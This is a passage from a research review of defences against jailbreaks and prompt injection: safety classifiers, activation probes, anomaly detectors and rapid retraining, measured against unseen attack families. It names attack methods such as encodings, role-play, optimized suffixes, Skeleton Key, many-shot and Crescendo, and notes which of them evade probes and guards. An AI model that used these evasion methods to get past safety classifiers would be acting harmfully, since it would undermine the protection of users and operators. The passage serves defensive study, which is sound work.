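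Dabas and colleagues found that ASCoT made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, while keeping over-refusal low. The project page also compares an ASCoT model with two commercial reasoning models. The ASCoT model resisted most of the attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

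The researchers also compared how the number of skills in the training data and the amount of data affected defense against new attacks, and concluded that covering more skills was the key. Training on prompts that combined several skills also gave more protection against elaborate attacks than training on simple prompts.

This is direct support for method diversity over sheer volume, but in models that answer requests, not in separate classifiers.

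### Whether a familiar description means detection

The reconstruction test compares descriptions of attacks, but a classifier has to recognize the attacks themselves. "Write the request in an unusual notation" describes Base64, classical Chinese and mathematical symbols equally well, yet prompts in these notations share almost no text. Sangfor's guard did poorly on classical Chinese and mathematical symbols until the company retrained it on each.

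Combining two familiar skills can also remove the evidence of both. A classifier trained on both role-play and Base64 may still miss a role-play script in Base64, because the encoding hides the words it relies on. The inpainting attack is an even harder case, because its natural-sounding prompts defeated MixAT on most requests even though a language model could probably describe them as a mixture of known skills.

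A dictionary of 397 primitives can also describe a great deal, since there are about 80 billion ways to choose five of them, even before weighting. Testing whether the fit is specific to jailbreaks would require measuring how well the same dictionary reconstructs ordinary writing techniques. Language models also tend to describe unfamiliar things in familiar terms, which would make new skills look more like old ones than they are.

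The test also covers only about three months of attacks after the cut-off, and academic papers often build openly on one another. The plateau is therefore decent evidence that published research was reusing ideas in late 2024, but weak evidence about attacks developed years later or by people who don't publish.

New skills are most likely to appear when attackers find a new way to search for prompts or when models gain a new ability. Optimized suffixes, for example, would probably have fallen outside a dictionary of earlier role-play and persuasion tricks. But once the dictionary has an entry for "append a meaningless string", it can explain every later suffix, including ones a classifier cannot recognize.

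A stricter definition would count a skill as new if a classifier trained on every primitive still missed attacks that used it. If those misses were concentrated among the skills with the largest reconstruction errors, the dictionary would help predict which attacks a classifier will miss.

### Adding methods to the training data

Other experiments have added attack methods to the training data and measured the effect. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarize their intended answer and check it against a safety policy before responding. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on 63,000 examples based on WildJailbreak, and another on 80,000 examples that also included attacks made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates.

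The table shows how often each version gave an unsafe answer to three attacks absent from both training sets.

| Unseen attack | WildJailbreak only | With three more methods |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 26% | 14% |
| ReNeLLM | 26% | 15% |
| DeepInception | 2% | 2% |

The extra methods nearly halved the failures on TAP and ReNeLLM. The second training set was also larger, but its size is probably not the main reason for the improvement. In a separate test, training on 500 examples drawn at random from the full set gave results comparable to training on all 80,000, although DeepInception was the only unseen attack in that test.

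In both TAP and PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises the prompt, so TAP is not very new to a model trained on PAIR. The form of the training also mattered more than the added attack methods. A model trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary responses failed against TAP 59% of the time, compared with 26% for the model trained on 63,000 examples to check its answers.

### The same number of examples from fewer methods

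Researchers can isolate the effect of method diversity only by varying the number of methods while keeping the number of examples fixed. *AttentionSwitch* did this on a very small scale, training every version of its defence on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and testing each version on five language models.

| Harmful training examples | Rejected, all nine attacks | Rejected, PAIR | Over-refusal |
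|---|---|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.2% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 96.6% | – | 10.1% |

The mixed set did no better than the best single method. But this test could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the undefended models already rejected 71% of the attacks on average, and only one of the nine attacks, PAIR, was clearly unlike all three training types. Six of the others were optimized strings, including GCG itself, and the remaining two were the plain requests and human-written jailbreaks. The choice of method made a noticeable difference against PAIR. Training on human-written jailbreaks worked best, perhaps because PAIR's prompts also read like natural language.

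Training on plain requests seems to work less well against more varied attacks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that a reasoning model trained this way resisted several known attacks, including requests in the past tense, much better than before, but was less robust against the many tactics in WildJailbreak.

### What separate classifiers show

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of attack families used to train a separate safety classifier while keeping the number of examples fixed. The available studies approximate this design in different ways.

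Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a small classifier on synthetic prompt injections. It was 100% accurate when the data was divided at random into training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the training data excluded obfuscated, split and multilingual attacks. Labelling every prompt an attack would have scored 66%. The classifier caught every attack in two categories it had trained on, even with new wording, but only 18% of obfuscated attacks.

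Adding 24 obfuscated and split attacks to a training set of more than 4,000 prompts raised the score on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data nor a larger model had a comparable effect. This is strong evidence that the failures were caused by attack methods missing from the training data. It doesn't show that training on a wider variety of other methods would have prevented them, since the 24 examples were of the same types that had been withheld.

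*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit for a detector that uses the protected model's output probabilities. After training on one attack, the detector caught others in the same group, but it needed similar examples in its training data to catch an attack. *GuardNet* (2026) attributes better results on unseen prompts to broader training data, but the added datasets also increased the number of examples, which could also explain the improvement. Its tests contained only 50 and 200 prompts.

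A few detectors transfer almost perfectly to attacks they weren't trained on. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector trained on three of four attack families caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the family left out, with no false positives. The four families use different methods but share the goal of making a model reveal its hidden instructions. Jailbreaks can be used for almost any harmful request, so a signal common to all of them is much harder to find.

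DARWIN comes closest to the missing experiment. It compared fixed and growing sets of attack strategies, and the growing set protected better against held-out families. But it counted strategies rather than families, and several strategies can belong to one family.

A cleaner test would train classifiers on the same 10,000 harmful requests, wrapped in attacks from one, two, four or eight families, and test each classifier on the same held-out family. It would include harmless prompts in the same wrappings and compare detection at a fixed false positive rate. Researchers would also need to repeat it with different choices of families, because training on two families could easily beat training on four if one of the two resembled the held-out attack.

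## Classifiers that read a model's internal activations, 2024 to 2026

Adversarial training and more varied training attacks change the examples a classifier learns from, but developers can also change the classifier's input. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe classifies the prompt from these numbers instead of the text. Anthropic uses probes in its deployed safeguards.

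### How a probe works

Most probes are linear. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of the user's message. The probe calculates

P(attack) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit labelled prompts and leaves the language model unchanged. For example, if *h* is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −1) and *b* is −1, then the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, *h* has 4,096 numbers at each layer. A probe adds very little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

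The argument for probes is that attacks with no text in common may still produce similar activations. A role-play script and a Base64 string share almost no words, but the model has to extract the same harmful request from both before it can answer. If a jailbreak moves the activations of a plain harmful request from *h* to *h* + *δ*, the sum inside σ changes by *w* · *δ*. A probe will detect a new family of attacks if the score stays above the threshold after that change.

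Yu and colleagues found that several families of jailbreak shift a model's activations toward those of harmless prompts. These jailbreaks therefore leave a common trace, but the same shift lowers the score from any probe that has learned to recognize harm.

### Evidence for a common trace

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between a model's activations on jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests. The vectors for different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and random vectors with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0.

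The researchers then used the vector from one type of jailbreak to steer the model's activations while it answered prompts of another type. This often made the model refuse jailbreaks that had previously worked, most consistently with Qwen 14B. Even the vector from GCG's meaningless suffixes helped against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a large part of each vector is specific to one type of jailbreak. Some of the part they share may come from length and complexity, since a jailbreak is nearly always more elaborate than the plain request. Elaborate harmless prompts would have that part too. The vector for jailbreaks that ask for a Wikipedia article on a harmful topic was less similar to the others and less useful against other types.

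*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes jailbreaks as subtle, structured changes to otherwise normal processing. Its defence estimates the layers at which a prompt looks most like a jailbreak and skips them. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts largely intact. The test prompts were new, but the attack methods may not have been.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

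*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against a common trace. The researchers assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods and ran them on five language models. An automated grader judged whether each attempt got a harmful answer. They then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

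On familiar attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers then excluded each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. The table shows average accuracy in that test for linear probes and two kinds of non-linear probe.

| Language model | Linear | Small neural network | Small transformer |
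|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Only the probes for Ministral, a model without explicit safety fine-tuning, kept most of their accuracy. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods succeed through different features of the prompt. Those features seem to affect the models' behaviour, because when the researchers used the small neural networks to push activations away from predicted jailbreak success, average compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21% to 5%.

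However, these probes have a different task from a safety classifier. Every prompt in the data contains a harmful request, and the probes predict which ones the model will answer. A safety classifier has to separate attacks from harmless prompts, and it might do this well without being able to predict which attacks will succeed.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this test. Half the attempts in the training data were successes, but each held-out set apparently contained all 300 attempts with one method, however few of them worked. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best method succeeded only 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The trained probes may have ranked the attempts reasonably well but predicted success too often. One simple signal of jailbreak success still looks unlikely, but the experiment is weak evidence about how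 well probes can detect successful jailbreaks.

*BASIS* (2026) reports nearly perfect transfer between types of prompt injection for probes that read a model's attention patterns. The researchers trained a probe on each of six types and tested it on the others. Every probe ranked attacks above harmless inputs perfectly. On unfamiliar types, log-loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 86% to 76%. But all six types plant an instruction in other text, and one combines other techniques, so this transfer is closer to recognizing variants than to recognizing a new family of attacks.

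### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin found the drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 using leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and ordinary prompts and emails. Fomin merged two small or similar collections, trained a probe on 16 of the resulting 17 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been held out once. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text.

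| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The probe for Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random attack below a random harmless prompt 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on datasets left out of its training. Its detection rate on these left-out datasets varied widely. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but only 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks and 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. Results also varied between language models, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

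The probe's false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron also rose, from under 1% when the training data included other Enron emails to about 17% when it included none. A likely reason is that many of the remaining emails in the training data contained injections.

Some of the fall in AUC may be an artefact of how it was calculated. Fomin trains a separate probe for each left-out dataset, then pools all the probes' scores to calculate one AUC. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so scores from different probes are not really comparable. This problem would also hurt a deployed probe, though, because it needs one threshold for all its traffic.

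A classifier's accuracy can also depend on which layer's activations it reads. On injections hidden in emails, code and tables, accuracy was 63% with layer 31 and 14% with layer 25, while on other datasets the two layers did about equally well. Cross-validation doesn't show which layer generalizes, because nearly every layer scores very well on familiar data. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on probes that read the model's response, therefore proposes comparing layers chosen by training AUC with layers chosen by performance on new jailbreak templates. It also proposes counting detections only among attacks that got a harmful answer.

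### Dataset shortcuts

Fomin tested whether a probe could be recognizing datasets instead of attacks by training another classifier to identify each prompt's source dataset from the raw activations. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept, such as toxic role-play. The measure of whether feature *j* is a shortcut is its retention,

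*r_j* = min over *i* of ( *w_j* without dataset *i* / *w_j* with all datasets ).

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and stays at 1.8 or above whichever dataset is left out, its retention is at least 0.9, and it probably reflects something general about attacks. If the weight drops to 0.1 without one of the datasets, the retention is 0.05, and the feature was mostly useful for recognizing that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 would change the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

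Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset evidently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so it is hard to delete one and keep the other.

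*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a probe that reads layer 8 of a model. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.643, but it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topics. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts much better, with an AUC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but missed all 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker targets the system.

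### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tested seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Method | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
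| The same, but more mildly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None comes close to the 8-point gap. The first method, which the paper describes as adversarial training, is the technique that Markov and colleagues tried on OpenAI's moderation classifier. It hides the source of each example and generates no attacks, so its failure is not evidence against the adversarial training of ReFAT or DARWIN.

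Averages also obscure large gains and losses on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Fomin tuned these methods reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

### Leaving out a whole category of attack

An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing a new family, because it leaves out every dataset in a category at once.

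| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections hidden in other text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The probe became much worse at detecting plain harmful requests when it was trained only on jailbreaks and injections. The two datasets of plain harmful requests produce similar activations, so training on one had improved detection of the other. Without either, the probe evidently learns much more about the form of attacks than about harm itself.

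For jailbreaks and injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by less than one point more in one case and exactly one point more in the other. These small differences can't show how a probe trained with no jailbreaks would handle them. The jailbreak category contains only two datasets, and several mixed datasets that also include jailbreaks and role-play attacks apparently stayed in the training data. Even with those datasets included, the probe's accuracy was only about 70%.

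### Probes and guard models at the same false positive rate

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two guard models and with Llama-3.1-8B itself, which Fomin asked to judge whether each prompt was safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on harmless datasets matched the other detector's. The probe's results are for datasets left out of training.

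| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden injections | Extraction attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
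| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At false positive rates of 3% or more, the probe was much better on hidden injections and at least as good on jailbreaks. At 0.4%, which is closer to a workable rate for a busy service, Prompt Guard 2 caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. The judge's results also depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Across four wordings, its detection rate on hidden injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

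The detectors in this comparison learned from different data, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reading activations. The probe trained on many kinds of prompt attack, including injections, whereas Llama Guard is designed to recognize harmful content. A fairer comparison would include a text classifier trained on the same prompts as the probe, which Fomin's does not.

More complex probes didn't reliably perform better. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.841 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe.

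### Detectors that never see a jailbreak in training

If probes pick up the style of their training attacks, one remedy is to train them without jailbreaks and flag whatever looks abnormal. Comparing *JBShield* (2025) with its successor helps show the drawbacks of this approach. JBShield uses one direction in the activations for toxic content and another for the jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both signals are strong enough. It needs 30 examples from each attack family, and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) says it assumes that the defender knows which family is in use.

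Derya and Sunar's own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs only harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. For each prompt it measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction, at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. This gives a list *f* of 15 numbers. RTV then calculates the distance from *f* to the typical values for a class,

*d* = √[ (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ) ],

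where μ holds the class averages and Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. With a single number, this is just the distance in standard deviations. If harmless prompts average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.35 has a distance of 3. RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both the harmless and the plain harmful examples. It therefore ignores ordinary harmful requests and relies on the model to refuse them.

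The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B, with RTV's threshold set for 5% false positives.

| Attack | JBShield, with examples of the family | RTV, without jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| SAA (a fixed template plus an optimized suffix) | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 97% | 100% |
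| Puzzler (gives indirect clues) | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

RTV scored 90% on average and JBShield 95%, a surprisingly small gap given that RTV uses no jailbreak examples. RTV fell behind mainly on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Derya and Sunar attribute the two largest gaps, on AutoDAN and PAIR, to the prompts producing activations close to those of harmless ones. The comparison is rough because JBShield's scores were probably calculated differently. Each attack had 50 prompts, but several of JBShield's scores can't be shares of 50 (97% would be 48.5 prompts).

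The JBShield paper also reports tests against adaptive attacks and describes JBShield's robustness as exceptional. Derya and Sunar report that JBShield detected about 0% of prompts from a newer attack aimed at it. RTV caught all 164 of these prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at 1%. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying the activations that this attack produces, so this result is weaker evidence of how RTV handles unfamiliar attacks than its results on the nine older attack families.

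### When the harmless prompts change

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best published scores for a detector trained without jailbreaks. The detector protects models that accept images as well as text. A linear probe at each layer, trained on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, estimates the probability that the input is harmful. A network called an autoencoder then compresses the list of probabilities *S* and tries to restore it, producing *Ŝ*. The autoencoder was trained only on safe inputs, so it should restore *S* poorly when the pattern across layers is unusual. The anomaly score is the squared error ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖².

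Across three models and five attacks that did not appear in training, the detector's AUC was at least 0.9997. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught at least 99.8% of the examples of each attack.

These scores depended on the choice of harmless test inputs. When the researchers used a different collection, the average AUC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, depending on the model, and the lowest score for a single attack was 0.891. False alarms are the greater problem, because the detector would probably have flagged a large share of the harmless inputs in the second collection. Their average anomaly score was above the recommended threshold on all three models. For LLaVA, the average was 0.107 and the threshold is 0.075.

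The layer probes were essential. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the probes' harm estimates, its average AUC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than guessing. Activations differ between prompts for many reasons unrelated to harm, so detecting unusual activations is not enough. The detector needed examples of harm, though not of jailbreaks, to isolate the relevant differences.

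Tuning GradSafe, a rival method, on labelled chatbot conversations raised its average AUC from 0.755 to 0.892 on one vision-language model but lowered it from 0.953 to 0.854 on another. The conversations came from a general collection and not from the five attacks, so the test doesn't show how tuning on known jailbreaks would have affected GradSafe.

### New goals are not new families

Some papers use "out-of-distribution" for a much easier test. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split a model's activations into two parts, one for what a prompt asks for (its goal) and one for how it presents the request (its framing). They trained it on pairs of prompts that share a goal or a framing. Their detector, FrameShield, flags prompts whose framing is unlike those of about 1,200 harmless prompts.

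The better of FrameShield's two versions was more accurate than JBShield on all eight models tested, scoring 74% to 94% against 59% to 75%. But the harmful prompts all came from one kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites a request to make it sound acceptable, and the network that separates a prompt's framing from its goal had been trained on such prompts. The paper's out-of-distribution test uses held-out goals (the payload) but the same kind of attack (the exploit), so it can't show whether FrameShield would detect a new family of attacks.

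Higher accuracy didn't always mean a better detector. On a second set of prompts, the other version of FrameShield had higher accuracy than JBShield on Mistral-7B (92% against 88%) but a much lower F1 (0.64 against 0.88).

### Twelve families at a realistic false positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of detectors that read a model's internal activations, testing four detectors on four language models and twelve jailbreak families. One detector was an ordinary linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful plain requests, so the jailbreak families were new to it. Another, MTK, compares each prompt with a reference set of 1,600 harmless and harmful examples.

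The table shows the average across the twelve families, with thresholds set on harmless prompts from real users.

| Language model | Probe: AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | MTK: AUC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 71% | 36% | 0.935 | 57% | 13% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68% | 42% | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 51% | 29% | 0.943 | 61% | 16% |
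| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40% | 19% | 0.912 | 55% | 37% |

The probe caught an average of 42% of jailbreaks on Llama-3 at a 1% false positive rate, the highest average any of the four detectors achieved at that rate. The jailbreaks were published attacks by people who knew nothing about the detectors. The result is fairly strong evidence both that a probe trained on plain harmful requests transfers to jailbreaks, since it catches far more than 1% of them, and that it misses most of them at a threshold a real service might use.

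Activations can be easier to disguise than text, as one attack family, SAA, shows. At 5% false positives, the linear probe caught 47% of SAA attacks on Mistral but almost none on the other three models. A simple filter that measures how improbable the text is caught all of them on three models and a quarter of them on Vicuna. Overall, the filter averaged only 12% to 25%, because most attack families use fluent language. SAA adds a suffix that makes the text improbable but also hides the attack from detectors that read activations. When the researchers removed the suffix from 850 SAA prompts, MTK's detection rate on Llama-3 rose from 0.7% to 96.9%.

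### Testing diversity and activations together

The same study is one of the few to test two of the candidate predictors under one protocol, because it also changed which attacks MTK used as references. At each layer, MTK finds the *k* harmless references closest to a prompt and counts how many harmful references are closer than each one. If *m_j* harmful references are closer than the *j*-th harmless one, that harmless reference is in place *j* + *m_j* overall, and the average place is

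*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σ *m_j*.

With *k* = 3 and counts of 0, 1 and 5, the average is 2 + 2 = 4. MTK then flags prompts whose averages follow an unusual pattern from layer to layer.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with SAA-style prompts and set the threshold again. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

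| Language model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-style references | Other 11 families, control | Other 11, with SAA-style references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On three models, including examples of the missing family largely fixed detection of that family, as 24 extra examples did for Akhi's prompt injection classifier. It didn't improve detection of the other families much on any model, and on Mistral it made detection of them far worse. Because the number of references stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of added variety than most. However, MTK is an anomaly detector, so changing its references alters the pattern it treats as normal. A trained probe might not lose as much detection of other families.

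MTK's results also depend heavily on the random choice of references. When the researchers redrew the references and changed nothing else, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. An experiment with a single reference set could therefore have supported almost any conclusion about how well MTK detects SAA on that model.

*BASIS* is a second, weaker test of the same combination. A probe trained on a mixture of all six types of injection gave better-calibrated probabilities than probes trained on a single type. It could not rank the attacks any better, because the single-type probes already ranked them perfectly. The mixture also included every type in the test, so none was new to the probe. ReFAT combines adversarial training and activations, the other pair of predictors, but in a model that answers requests rather than in a classifier. None of these experiments compares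 all three predictors on the same held-out attack families.

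## Retraining after a new attack family appears, 2024 to 2026

Adding examples of a missing attack family largely repaired detection for MTK on three models, for Akhi's prompt injection classifier and for Sangfor's guard. The damage from a new family therefore depends partly on how long a developer takes to find such examples and use them. The exposure runs from the first successful use of the attack to the release of an updated classifier:

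exposure = time to notice + time to collect examples + time to retrain + time to release.

Researchers have measured the two middle terms fairly well. There is much less evidence about the first, which may often be the longest.

### From confirmation to a new model

Ming and colleagues give the most detailed timings, from Sangfor's updates between April and June 2026.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the threat | No figure |
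| Confirming it and collecting at least 30 examples | About 2 hours |
| Generating about 4,000 training examples | About 5 hours |
| Checking and selecting them | About 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning the guard | About 6 hours |
| Further training, needed in two of six rounds | About 8 hours |
| Release review | No figure |

When Sangfor's staff labelled examples by hand, the same work took 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle three or four new threats a month. The automated process handled 14 of 15 threats in about two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the training examples were weak in that language.

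Faster retraining may shorten total exposure only modestly. If an attack works for two weeks before anyone notices it, cutting the later steps from 90 hours to 16 reduces exposure by about a sixth, from 17.8 days to 14.7.

The choice of training examples affects the retrained guard's accuracy as well as the speed of retraining. Sangfor's system runs the deployed guard eight times on each generated example and keeps every example that gets a wrong or uncertain answer in any run. It then adds some easy examples, favouring the class that the guard already handles well. For gambling, this left 2,740 of the 4,000 examples and gave an F1 of 0.99, against 0.97 with all of them. With the hard examples alone, F1 was 0.90 and the guard overcorrected, flagging 8.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1.5%.

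### Learning from one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence can learn from one or a few examples of a new attack. They used six attack strategies and made an altered version of each, to imitate attackers who adjust a jailbreak after the defence improves.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target answers | Adds translation, random characters and misspellings |
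| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or Python script | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Writes the user's messages in Base64 or with digits in place of letters |
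| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for three language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each strategy, another model read a successful example, summarized the method and tried 1,000 times to write a similar jailbreak for a different harmful request.

Five defences used these generated variants. The first fine-tuned the guard on them and an equal number of harmless prompts. The second had a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The third trained a simple classifier on prompt embeddings, and the fourth showed the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt. The fifth added a short safety reminder to the user's message.

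Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. An attack that had succeeded half the time would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and its altered version about 3%, which is still useful to an attacker who can try many times.

The altered attacks are variants because they mostly keep the method that makes the original work, and the guard had trained on imitations of every original. Morse code, for instance, replaces one encoding with another. Crescendo in Base64 is closer to a new attack, but it combines two methods already covered in training, since the cipher examples included encoded requests. Peng and colleagues never left a whole strategy out of training, so the 15-fold reduction does not measure protection against a new family.

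Regular expressions also cut success on the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned guard did. A pattern that matches long runs of two- and three-digit numbers will catch a request written in ASCII codes but miss the same request in Morse code. The embedding classifier has a similar weakness because it learns weights for a numerical summary produced by a fixed method, and altering the prompt can change that summary. Fine-tuning changes how the guard itself processes text, which probably explains why it lost less of its effect.

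### Generated variants and refusals

The generated variants were responsible for much of the improvement. Across the original and altered attacks, the success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% with no variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy. The success rates against regular expressions and the embedding classifier only roughly halved. When Peng and colleagues used fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so variety within each strategy must have mattered.

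More capable models also wrote more useful variants for training. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with variants from the strongest model tested than with those from the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models became more capable. Some variants were wrong. For example, one imitation of Skeleton Key asked how to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Training the guard on such a prompt labeled as an attack teaches it to flag a harmless request.

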